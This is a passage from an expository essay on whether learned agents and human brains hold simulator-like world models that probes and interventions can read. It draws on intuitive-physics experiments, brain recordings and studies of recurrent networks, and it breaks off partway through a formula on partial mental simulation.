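# Do learned agents contain simulator-like world models that interpretability tools can read?

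## What counts as a simulator inside an agent, and what it means to read one

A simulator is a system that holds a description of part of the world, advances it step by step by a rule, and uses the result to make predictions. Engineers write simulators by hand for weather, games and robots. The idea that minds contain something similar goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small-scale models of reality. A later version is the hypothesis that people have an intuitive physics engine, a noisy mental simulation of physical events.

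The same question now arises for artificial agents, programs that take in observations and choose actions. Most use neural networks, which are large systems of arithmetic operations whose settings are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. A network that correctly predicts where a ball will go may contain a simulator, or it may use a method that needs much less computation, and we often can't tell which from its predictions alone. Anyone who wants to check what an agent predicts and plans therefore has to look inside it.

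### A ball in a box

A ball moves along a line between walls at 0 and 10. It is at position 3, moving right at 2 units per step. Its position and velocity make up its state, the variables that, together with any later actions, determine what happens next. The transition rule maps the present state to the next one. In this example, the rule adds the velocity to the position and, if the result lies beyond a wall, reflects the position back across that wall and reverses the velocity. If an agent could push the ball, the push would be another input to the rule.

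| Step | Old position plus velocity | Position after the wall check | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | −2 |

Each row takes the row above it as input. Such a chain of predictions is called a rollout, and errors in one step carry into the next. A rule that moved the ball 1.9 units per step instead of 2 would be wrong by 0.1 after one step and by 0.5 after five.

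Rendering turns a state into an observation, such as a picture of the line with a dot where the ball is. Steps 3 and 4 give the same picture, a dot at 9, although the ball is about to strike the wall in step 3 and is moving away from it in step 4. A single picture is therefore not a state. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), a company essay, makes the same distinction. It says the state includes every position and velocity, while a renderer produces only what a viewer would see. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, also define a simulator as something that holds a state, advances it and renders it. One of their test worlds is a larger version of the ball in the box, with two discs moving in a plane. Its state is eight numbers, because each disc has a position and a velocity in two dimensions.

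The rollout predicts that the ball will hit the right-hand wall first, between steps 3 and 4. A heuristic is a shortcut rule that gives an answer without advancing a state. Here, the rule that a ball moving right will hit the right-hand wall first predicts the same wall. It uses only the sign of the velocity, and it is never wrong in this box.

The two differ on other questions. The heuristic can't predict where the ball will be at step 5. And if friction takes 0.5 off the velocity after every step, the ball goes to 5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8, and stops there. A simulator gives that answer once somebody changes one line of its rule, whereas the heuristic still gives "right" even though the ball never arrives.

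A heuristic can always be patched. For example, dividing the distance to the wall by the velocity, (10 − 3)/2, gives the moment of impact, 3.5 steps, without a rollout. With enough patches, a heuristic could match a simulator on every question in a fixed test. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the extreme example of a look-up table of move sequences that could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, and says it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. Good performance by a trained network can be nearly as misleading. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

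### Three meanings of "world model"

A world model, in the broad sense, is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its environment will change. It need not be built like a simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, and the literature uses it in at least three ways.

Li and colleagues give the weakest definition, which requires only a representation of the current state. They deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces a camera image to the robot's place on a floor plan. For the ball, such a model would contain the 3 and the 2 but not how they change.

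In a stronger sense, a simulator is a predictor of the next state. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a learned function that takes the current state and action and returns the predicted next state and reward. In terms of the table, the function uses one row to predict the next, and it can be accurate one row ahead without being accurate ten rows ahead.

The strongest meaning is a full simulator that an agent uses for planning. The agent proposes several courses of action, simulates each one, compares the outcomes and acts on the best. Forecasting and choosing are still separate jobs. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats the world model as descriptive and the planner as normative, and warns that conflating them hides whether a failure began in wrong dynamics or in a wrong objective or search. On this account, video generators are world models without planners.

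*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by Melanie Mitchell, uses the solar system to explain how Jacob Andreas of MIT sorts models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table returns stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. The orrery is a difficult case for anyone testing a network, because it predicts motion well but provides no way to change the forces.

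People also disagree about which of these abilities matters most. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that understanding the present situation should come first and that prediction should serve it. Others judge a world model mainly by how well it predicts future states. The choice affects what counts as evidence, because a probe can support the claim that a model represents the present state, but showing that it can predict requires rollouts.

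World models also differ in where they come from. An explicit simulator is a component that designers put into the agent to hold a state and advance it, so they know where it is. An implicit world model develops during training, in a network with no part designed to hold one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies an agent that may have an implicit world model. The agent learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error and has no model component, but its activations represent the states and actions it will go through next.

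An explicit simulator can still be hard to read, because many are neural networks whose states are lists of unlabelled numbers. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) reviewed 163 papers that implement world models and found only 6 that let users query the state of objects, or physical parameters, while the model runs. For the rest, an outsider who wants the ball's position has to extract it.

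### Probes and interventions

Suppose a network receives pictures of the ball and predicts the next picture. To do this, it computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations. In Brodjian and colleagues' networks, a researcher can record 512 activations at each of nine points. No activation is labeled "position", but if the network tracks the ball, some combination of activations represents the ball's state. That combination is the latent state.

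A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network many times, records the activations and the ball's true position, and fits the probe to these pairs. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. For example, if three activations are *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, a probe that computes *a* + *b* gives a position of 3. The position is decodable if the probe also gives the right position on runs that the researcher left out of the fitting.

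A probe can decode a variable that the network itself has not computed. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself, which is one reason researchers prefer simple ones. The input may also already contain the answer. For example, if a network receives two successive pictures with the ball at positions 3 and 5, subtracting the positions gives the velocity, so decoding velocity from the network shows little about what it has learned. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input.

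An intervention goes further by changing the activations and observing what the network does. To move the ball from 3 to 6 in the example, the smallest change that satisfies the probe adds 1.5 to *a* and 1.5 to *b*, so that 2.5 + 3.5 = 6. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If it uses *a* and *b*, the predicted picture should show the ball at 8, which is 6 plus the velocity of 2. But the later layers may use only *c*, which also held the position. The prediction then stays at 5 although the probe now reads 6, because the probe accurately decoded the position from activations that the later layers don't use.

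*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that a good edit must also be selective. For example, it should move the ball without changing its speed or spoiling the rest of the picture. Both tools belong to the researcher, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that they are not part of the agent and that the agent does not need them. A successful probe shows that a person can read the state, but not whether or how the agent uses it.

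### Four tests

An agent contains a readable simulator if it passes four tests: a researcher can decode the agent's representation of the world's state, a researcher can edit that representation, it advances as the world does, and the agent uses it to choose actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar series of levels, from consistent states through faithful responses to interventions to usefulness for decisions. These levels don't strictly build on each other, since some agents do well on a higher one while failing a lower one.

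An auditor can use decoding to learn what information was available to an agent. After a driving agent hits a cyclist, investigators would want to know whether its activations contained the cyclist's position. If they did, the fault probably lies later, in prediction or choice. If no probe can find the position, the fault is more likely in perception, though the probes may have been too weak.

Editing lets the auditor rule out an idle variable like *a* + *b* above and ask what-if questions that nobody would test on a road, such as what the agent would predict if the cyclist were a metre further left. Accurate decoding does not guarantee that editing will work. Brodjian and colleagues could decode accurately from every network they trained, but in their world of moving discs, edits along the probes for the discs' continuous positions and velocities failed. A different method, which maps the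 desired state directly to a full set of activations, succeeded on the same network. A failed edit may therefore be due to the editing method, so it does not prove that the network has no state to set.

The test of advancing has an exact form. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write *s* for the state, *a* for the action, **f** for the world's transition rule, **r** for the encoding of a state into activations and **f̂** for the network's own rule. The dynamics are faithful when

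**f̂**(**r**(*s*), *a*) = **r**(**f**(*s*, *a*)).

For the ball, encoding "position 3, velocity 2" and then applying the network's rule must give the same numbers as letting the ball roll to 5 and encoding the result. Each state must also have its own encoding. An encoder given one picture at a time would break this second condition for the ball at 9.

Decoding a state accurately doesn't show that the transition rule is accurate. In a simulated task where a cart has to swing up a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise only to the transition rule and left the state perfectly readable. The probes still scored perfectly, but the rollouts and the reward got worse. One successful edit isn't enough evidence either, because its effect may fade over later steps. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected the activations of a world model of the platform game CoinRun, using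 values computed from the real next frame. The correction raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps after the editing stopped, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit, so the gain had shrunk from 24.2 points to 8.7.

Auditors want to read an agent's rollouts because the harm in a plan often lies several steps ahead. A rollout can still be worth reading when its dynamics are unfaithful to the environment. If the agent acts on a mistaken forecast, the auditor needs to see that forecast, along with an outside reference that shows the mistake.

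An agent can contain an accurate model without using it to choose actions. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a state good enough for predicting observations may lack distinctions that matter for reward, and says the field's evaluation mistakes include treating probes or video prediction as evidence of planning. Conversely, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents with learned world models, could earn high reward even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. Training may have taught the agents task-specific shortcuts, or the parts of the network that choose and value actions may hold their own predictive information.

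The direct way to check whether an agent uses a decoded plan is to alter the plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this kind of experiment on Sokoban agents, where interventions along the probes' directions succeeded significantly more often than interventions along random ones. Without such a result, an auditor who approves a safe-looking rollout has approved a forecast that may not affect the agent's next action.

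## The mental physics engine and the evidence that people use it

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) made the hypothesis of an intuitive physics engine much easier to test by writing it as a computer program. The program takes a description of a block tower and returns a judgment about it, which the researchers could compare with the judgments of people who saw the same tower on a screen.

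### From a tower to a judgment

Take a stack of ten blocks and the question "Will it fall?" The model answers in four steps:

1. It starts from where the blocks really are and blurs their positions, because nobody can tell from a picture exactly where a block sits. The parameter σ (sigma) sets how far an imagined position may stray from the true one.
2. It draws one arrangement at random from this blur. It also adds a small push, such as a breeze or a bump, whose strength depends on the parameter φ (phi). A third parameter, μ (mu), sets how much heavier the heavy blocks are than the light ones in towers that mix the two.
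3. It runs approximate physics on that arrangement. A physics program called the Open Dynamics Engine moves the blocks forward in short time steps, under gravity, friction and collisions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws and averages the outcomes. For "Will it fall?" the output is the average share of blocks that fell.

Step 3 is a rollout like the one for the ball in the box. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write the engine's transition rule as

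*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ Φ(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, Φ is the engine, and the sign ~ means that the next state is a random draw from a range of possibilities. The ball's rule always gave the same next row. In this more general version each step can add some randomness, especially at collisions, on top of the doubt about where things were at the start.

The engine's output has the same form as its input, so any question that applies to the present scene, such as where the ball is, also applies to a predicted one. One batch of simulations can therefore predict whether a tower will fall, which way it will fall and which blocks will fall first. A heuristic such as "tall towers fall" predicts only whether the tower will fall.

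How many simulations does a person run? Suppose that 70% of the possible simulations of some tower end in a fall, and that a person runs four. If each run counts simply as a fall or no fall, which is a little cruder than the model's share of blocks, the standard error of the person's estimate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 4) ≈ 0.23.

Four simulations give a very noisy estimate. The person will see four falls 24% of the time, three falls 41% of the time, two falls 26% of the time, and one or none 8% of the time. About a third of the time, the person will estimate a 50% or lower chance of falling for a tower that falls in most simulations. Somebody who judged the same tower twice would give two different estimates about 70% of the time. But if 13 people judge the tower six times each, their 78 judgments pool 312 simulations, and the standard error of the average drops to about 0.03. A group's average can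 thus follow the model closely even though each member's judgments are unreliable.

Battaglia and colleagues used this relation in reverse. They compared the variation in people's answers to the same tower with the variation in the model's answers, and concluded that people base a judgment on roughly three to seven simulations. This estimate is accurate only if the variation comes from sampling. Lapses of attention would also add variation, which would make the estimate too low.

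### What the tower experiments found

In the first experiment, 13 people judged 60 towers on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average judgments correlated with the model's at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model fit best with σ at 0.2, a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, and φ at 0.2, about a light tap. The participants saw what each tower really did after judging it, but they didn't seem to learn the answers from this feedback. Ten new people who got no feedback gave nearly the same average judgments, with a correlation of 0.95 between the groups.

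With the noise removed (σ and φ set to zero), the model simulated each tower exactly, and its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.64. People agreed with the exact simulation on only 66% of the towers. One tower stood, although almost any small shift in its blocks would have brought it down. Both people's ratings and the noisy model's predictions placed it among the least stable towers in the set.

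The later experiments changed the question or the scene but changed the model as little as possible. Each included a comparison with a version of the model that lacked some piece of knowledge.

| Task | Correlation of people with the full model | Version with something removed | Its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | No noise | 0.64 |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | No noise | 0.61 |
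| Will it fall? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.80 | Ignores mass | 0.63 |
| In which direction? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.78 | Ignores mass | 0.41 |
| Somebody bumps the table from an unknown side: will more red or yellow blocks fall off? | 0.89 | Ignores obstacles on the table | 0.68 |
| The same, with an arrow showing the side | 0.86 | Ignores obstacles and arrow | 0.58 |

The mass experiments used pairs of towers with identical geometry, in which only the colours showed which blocks were heavy. People judged the two towers in a pair differently, which a rule based on geometry alone cannot explain. The heavy blocks weighed ten times as much as the light ones. A ratio of 8 fitted people's judgments best, though 10 fitted almost as well.

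Some of the comparisons are less decisive. Removing only the arrow from the last task lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.82, which was not a significant difference. The fit also doesn't show where the noise comes from, because blurring the positions and adding random pushes change the predictions in similar ways. Several pairs of σ and φ close to the best one fit about as well.

Battaglia and colleagues also built models that predicted people's judgments without simulation, using learned combinations of geometric features such as the number of blocks, their positions and their heights. These models did worse than the engine in every experiment, sometimes much worse, and also in a follow-up where all the towers had the same height. The researchers had to tailor the features to each task, whereas the engine needed only a new question or a new setting for mass or pushes. These results are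 good evidence that people don't rely on a short list of visual cues, but weaker evidence that they don't use a large learned function that goes straight from picture to judgment. Models of that kind were much less capable in 2013 than they are now.

Memory can work surprisingly well on simple problems. Smith and colleagues describe a model that infers which of two colliding objects is heavier from a weighted average of just 50 earlier collisions, and it performs about as well as people. They doubt that the method extends to towers, because blocks can stack in so many ways that a new tower may resemble nothing in memory. Response times also suggest that people use more than one method. When people judge how turning one gear affects another further along a chain, they take longer for longer chains, as they would if they worked through the gears one by one. Some of them then discover a rule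 that lets them skip these steps.

In the encyclopedia article *Intuitive Physics*, Ullman (2026) finds no strong consensus on whether people mainly simulate or mainly rely on features and heuristics. Critics of the simulation view cite mistakes that no realistic simulation would make, such as judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

### Shortcuts from video games

An accurate simulation of every object in a room would be far too slow to help anyone catch a falling cup. *Mind Games* (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, 2017) points out that game programmers have the same problem, because a game has to produce believable motion in real time on limited hardware. Programmers solve it with very rough approximations of physics, and the paper proposes that the mind may use similar ones.

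Many game engines store each object twice, as a detailed shape for display and a crude solid body, often just a box, for calculating movement and collisions. If people do the same, that would explain why some familiar toys are puzzling. A balancing bird rests on the tip of its beak but looks as if it must topple. If the mind replaces the bird with a plain solid of even density, the centre of mass moves away from the beak, so the simulation predicts a fall. The same simplification would predict that a roly-poly toy, which rights itself because of a weight in its base, stays down when tipped over.

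The distinction may also explain an odd result with infants. A toy duck goes behind a screen and a toy truck comes out on the other side. When the screen drops to reveal only one object, one-year-olds are surprised and younger babies are not, although ten-month-olds can tell a duck from a truck when both are in view. Perhaps the younger babies track the bodies, which are about the same size and shape. If so, a change of body should be noticeable when a change of shape is not. Ullman and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports this, in which young children under memory load noticed when a toy duck turned into goo but missed a toy car turning into a shoe.

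Engines also skip calculations for things that don't move. They treat walls and floors as static and never calculate the forces on them. People seem to make the same assumption. When the walls of a room secretly slide, adults and children inside take the movement for their own and lose their balance. Movable objects at rest are "asleep", and the engine skips them until something hits them. When a rolling ball A strikes a resting ball B, the engine wakes B at once, but if A stops, it puts A to sleep only several steps later. People likewise tend to see A as making B move and seldom see B as making A stop, although Newton's laws treat the two balls alike.

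Two more shortcuts concern how objects interact. The first is a separate module that detects collisions. Ullman and colleagues expect this module to add its own noise, and they cite work in which collisions made people's predictions more uncertain. The second is to replace some of the physics with constraints. For two weights on a pulley, an engine can skip calculating the tension in the rope and require that one side goes down as far as the other goes up.

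Most of these matches came after the fact, and the account is hard to refute because it can add another shortcut for every new error. The goo result is stronger evidence than the balancing bird because it followed from the idea of separate bodies, which was meant to explain the bird. Ullman and colleagues don't claim that every part of a game engine has a mental counterpart, and they accept that people solve some physical problems by qualitative reasoning without simulation.

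If the account is right, it also affects what a probe of a person's physics engine should find. A probe for the duck's outline would find something closer to a box, and a probe for a sleeping object's velocity might find no entry. Neither result would mean that the person had no simulator.

### Simulating what did not happen

An engine can simulate events that never happened, so it can help judge causes. Suppose ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate. To find out whether A made the difference, a simulator removes A from the starting state, runs the same rule again and checks where B ends up. A gets most of the credit if B misses the gate in nine runs out of ten, and very little if B goes through anyway in nine out of ten. The actual collision can be identical in both cases, with only the gate's position changed, so a heuristic based only on the collision can't tell them apart.

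Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tested this idea in 2017 by tracking people's eyes while they judged whether one billiard ball had caused another to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. The participants looked towards where the second ball would have gone if the first had not been there. Their causal judgments were stronger the surer they were that the outcome would have been different.

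These eye movements are useful because they come before the answer. Many different calculations could produce a rating, but few of them would lead someone to look at part of the table that no ball crosses. Still, a glance shows only where a person expects the ball to go. If the ball is rolling straight, someone extending a line would look at the same place as someone simulating the motion step by step.

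### Physical variables in brain scans

Brain recordings offer a way past this limit, because brain activity should carry traces of a simulator's state as well as its answers. In 2016 Jason Fischer and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity, to look for the brain regions involved. In their main task, people watched a video of a tower of coloured blocks and either predicted where it would fall or judged which colour had more blocks. The videos were the same for both questions, but some regions responded more to the physical one. Smith and colleagues report that these regions also respond when people just watch physical events. Researchers now call these regions the physics network. They lie in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, and in parts of the frontal lobe that help to plan movement.

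A region could respond more to the physical question just because that question demands more effort. In *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) tested this by scanning 20 people. They found that the physics network was separate from a general network that responds to many kinds of demanding tasks.

It's less clear that the network handles physical information from every sense. In Smith and colleagues' account, the engine draws on hearing and touch as well as sight, and people can use the sounds of a hidden ball bouncing through a box of pegs to work out where it went in. But *Does the Fronto-Parietal Physics Network Respond to Auditory Stimuli?*, an experiment with five participants, found that the network's response to sounds stayed near baseline.

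None of this shows that the network represents any particular physical variable. To test for that, researchers use decoders, which are probes for brain activity. In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019) showed people videos of objects whose behaviour revealed their mass. Activity in the physics regions carried information about mass that generalized across different scenarios, materials and amounts of friction. It also generalized across videos with different amounts of motion, so the decoder was probably not just picking up large movements. R. T. Pramod and colleagues later decoded whether a scene was physically stable. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers have been able to decode such properties only from the physics regions.

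A physics engine needs to represent mass, which can't be seen directly, so a brain that encodes mass has one of the ingredients of a simulator. But an object's mass doesn't change as it rolls, so decoding mass can't show that the brain updates the object's state over time. Stability is already a prediction, or at least a summary of one, but decoding it can't show whether the brain reached it by simulating what would happen or by using a visual cue such as an overhang.

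In a further study in 2025, Pramod's group used decoding to show that the physics network carried information about contact that people predicted as well as contact that they saw. In some of the videos, an object either hit or missed another one. Others showed only part of the object's path, enough for a viewer to tell whether a collision was coming.

This is evidence that the network represents a future state, but it doesn't show how the brain produces that representation. Functional MRI is poorly suited to finding out, because its signal rises and falls over several seconds, too slowly to track a ball that crosses the screen in one second.

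Other work complicates the idea of a single physics engine in one part of the brain. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* reviews evidence that early visual areas also take part, and that their activity for an inferred scene resembles their activity for a seen one. In the terms used for the ball in the box, the brain may render some of its simulations as well as run them. The programme of a Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, still listed as open questions what the network computes and whether people need it for physical reasoning. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that different physical tasks draw on a common mental resource, but acknowledges that a set of sufficiently general rules might supply it just as well as simulation.

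### A collision before contact

Electrodes inside the brain record activity much faster than a scanner. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded from two men with paralysed limbs who had implants in the superior parietal lobule, one of the regions in the physics network. Only one of them, RD, still had an implant that could pick up the firing of what the researchers call units, which are individual neurons or small clusters of them.

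RD saw tower videos like those in the scanner studies. He also watched short clips of everyday physical events, such as falling dominoes, and of people talking or comforting each other. A decoder trained to separate physical questions from colour questions about the towers also separated the physical clips from the social ones, with up to 91.7% accuracy. This generalization is impressive, but the decoder identifies only the kind of scene or question that RD is dealing with, not the position of a block or anything else that a simulator could update over time.

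The collision task comes closer. RD watched a cylinder roll towards a bowl, or a cube fly towards a mug, and either hit or miss. The recordings differed between hits and misses as early as 600 milliseconds before contact. A decoder trained only on the cylinder clips predicted hits by the cube 300 milliseconds ahead, and one trained only on the cube clips predicted hits by the cylinder 400 milliseconds ahead. The signal therefore wasn't tied to one type of object or motion. RD looked at slightly different places before hits and misses in the cube clips, but not in the cylinder clips, so his gaze can't explain a signal that carries over between them.

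Most of the units that distinguished hits from misses before contact also preferred physics in the other tasks. Of the 369 units with that preference, 12.2% made the distinction, compared with 1.3% of the 76 units with the opposite preference.

Bougou and colleagues describe these results as a neural basis for a world model, partly because activity from the same population also revealed which hand movement RD intended to make. But their decoder for prediction has only two outputs, hit and miss. A brain could predict a hit from the direction in which the cylinder is rolling, using a heuristic like the one for the ball in the box. Bougou and colleagues list step-by-step updating among the open questions.

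To show that a state is being advanced, a recording has to contain the intermediate states in the right order, and those states have to correspond to where things are. Decoding the last state early isn't enough. Ullman gives an example of a computation that fails this condition. A computer can rotate an object in steps by swapping rows and columns in a table of its coordinates. The first and last tables are correct, but the tables in between don't describe the object partway through its turn.

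### Tracking a ball that nobody can see

Rishi Rajalingham, Mehrdad Jazayeri and their colleagues designed a task that focuses mainly on the intermediate states. It resembles the computer game Pong. A ball crosses the screen from left to right, sometimes bouncing off the top or bottom wall, and the player moves a paddle up or down to meet it at the far edge. Partway across, the ball goes behind a large rectangle and stays hidden, typically for a little under a second, until it reaches the paddle.

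A player could mentally follow the hidden ball along its path, or calculate the endpoint directly from the ball's position and velocity before it vanishes. Both methods can give the right answer, so the researchers had to look for subtler differences between them.

In *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022) first compared the errors that twelve people and two monkeys made on 200 versions of the task. Versions that made people miss in a particular direction tended to make monkeys miss in the same direction. On a scale where 1 means identical error patterns, the similarity was 0.89 between monkeys and people, close to the 0.95 among people. The monkeys also handled 150 new versions at the first attempt, which rules out simple memorization.

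The researchers then trained several hundred recurrent neural networks, which carry activity over from one time step to the next, to play the same game. Some learned only to move the paddle to the right place. Others also had to report the ball's position, either only while it was visible or until the end, including after it disappeared. None of the networks were trained on human or monkey behaviour. Networks that never had to track the ball could still learn the task, so good play doesn't require a simulation.

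The networks differed in how closely their mistakes resembled those of people. Skill at the game explained only about 1% of this variation, while how well a simple decoder could read the hidden ball's position from a network explained 36%. The researchers suspected that tracking might help merely by making a network's activity smoother, so they trained another set of networks for slow, smooth activity without tracking. These resembled people more than the basic networks did, but less than the ones that tracked the ball.

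The tracking networks fairly clearly advance a state from one step to the next. Once the ball is out of sight, the network receives no information about it, so each new position must come from the network's own activity one step earlier. Updating a position also requires a velocity. Velocity was decodable from the networks, and became more so while the ball was hidden, even though they were trained only on position.

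Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded 1,889 neurons in the monkeys, in a frontal area important for timing. A linear decoder recovered the ball's position both before and after it disappeared, using the same weights. The correlation with the true position was 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The vertical figure is more informative because the ball always moves to the right, so its horizontal position closely tracks elapsed time. The decoder also worked across trials with and without a bounce.

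The correlation with the ball's position stayed above 0.6 when the researchers controlled for eye movements, hand movements and the time within the trial. They needed these controls because the monkeys were free to move their eyes and hands, and their gaze tended to approach the hidden ball, so the decoder might have been reading eye movements.

They also compared the monkeys' brain activity with the activity of the networks, which they had trained before making the recordings. The more precisely a network represented the hidden ball, the more its activity resembled the monkeys'. This relation accounted for 52% of the variation among networks. The tracking networks were on average slightly worse at the game than the others, and further from the monkeys' level of skill, so their resemblance to the monkeys' brains didn't come from playing more like the monkeys overall.

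In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues widened the comparison to models that learn from rich visual scenes. Many strong models matched the neural and behavioural data poorly. The models that matched best predict the future in latent space, meaning they forecast their own compressed description of the scene instead of its pixels.

The monkey recordings are the best evidence so far that a brain advances a physical state, since the activity keeps tracking the ball while it is hidden. They do not establish this, for three reasons. First, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over repeated trials and combined neurons from different days, so the smooth path they decoded is an average that may not have occurred in any single trial. Second, the frontal area may be receiving the ball's position from another brain region that computes the rollout.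 Third, nobody altered the activity to see whether the monkey would move the paddle to a different place. Of the four tests, the recordings pass decoding and make a good case for advancing, but nobody has yet tried editing or tested use directly.

Within about a quarter of a second of the ball starting to move, long before it disappeared, the monkeys' neurons carried information about where it would end up. When this early signal was wrong, the monkeys tended to be wrong in the same direction. None of the networks predicted this result, and information about the endpoint built up only gradually in them.

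The endpoint may have been decodable partly because the decoder did most of the calculation itself. The ball's early position and velocity were also decodable, and they nearly suffice to predict the endpoint. But Rajalingham and colleagues think the brain may make a quick estimate of the endpoint and then refine it by following the ball. If so, experiments that test simulation against heuristics could give conflicting results because people and monkeys can use both.

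## Where human physical judgment departs from simulation

The tower model matched people's average judgments closely, but a good enough heuristic could have matched many of them too. Critics of the simulation view have therefore looked for judgments that no simulator would produce, and for questions that people answer more easily than they could by simulating.

### Two events rated likelier than one

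In *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020), 60 people watched clips of a pink sphere falling towards a field with a hole in it while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, well before the two could meet. People saw eight of the scenes twice, with other scenes in between. One time, they judged how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass. The other time, they judged how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

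On average, people gave a 44.7% probability to a hit followed by a landing on the grass, but 37.4% to a landing on the grass with or without a hit. Adding the hit can't make the landing more likely, and psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous with a description of a politically active woman called Linda, whom 85% of people judged more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

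Somebody who counts outcomes over full simulations can't make this mistake. Suppose a person runs five:

| Simulation | Cannonball hits | Sphere lands on grass | Counts towards "grass" | Counts towards "hit and grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | | | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |

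Every simulation counted in the last column is also counted in the one before it, so the last column's total can never be larger than the previous one's. This would be true even of a simulator with badly wrong physics, although its rows would be different.

People answered the two questions at different times, so they may have run new simulations for each, and chance could reverse the order of their estimates. If the true shares are 40% for the grass and 35% for both events, and a person runs four simulations per question, the estimate for both events will come out higher 30% of the time and lower 42% of the time. The error should disappear when averaged over many people and scenes, but 72% of the participants gave the two events together a higher average rating than the grass alone.

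Two further experiments repeated the result. The effect size in the table is the average difference divided by how much it varied between people.

| Scenes | People | Both events | Single event | Difference (points) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 44.7% | 37.4% | 7.3 | 0.56 |
| The same, three wordings | 180 | 46.5% | 39.4% | 7.2 | 0.58 |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 43.2% | 33.1% | 10.1 | 0.59 |
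| One ball that may bounce into a tube | 100 | 34.7% | 31.0% | 3.7 | 0.34 |
| Still picture of a block tower | 100 | 44.8% | 40.0% | 4.8 | 0.33 |

The 180 people helped test whether the wording caused the error. Some might have read the longer question as asking how likely the sphere was to land on the grass *if* the cannonball hit it. So one group judged how likely it was that both events would happen, with the landing mentioned before the hit. That group made the error just as much.

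The error isn't universal, though. The same 100 people judged all three of the later scene types, which the researchers had chosen after trying a few designs. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning*, a separate project, found the error in some new tasks but not in others. In follow-up work, the size of a person's error in physics didn't correlate with that of their error on problems like Linda's, which suggests the physical version has its own cause.

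### Leaving out the cannonball

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) proposed such a cause in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They think people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out.

Write *H* for a hit, *G* for a landing on the grass and *p*(*S*) for the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The person's average estimate for the grass is then

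*p*(*G*) = *p*(*S*) × [*p*(*H*) × *p*(*G*|*H*) + (1 − *p*(*H*)) × *p*(*G*|no *H*)] + (1 − *p*(*S*)) × *p*(*G*|no *H*),

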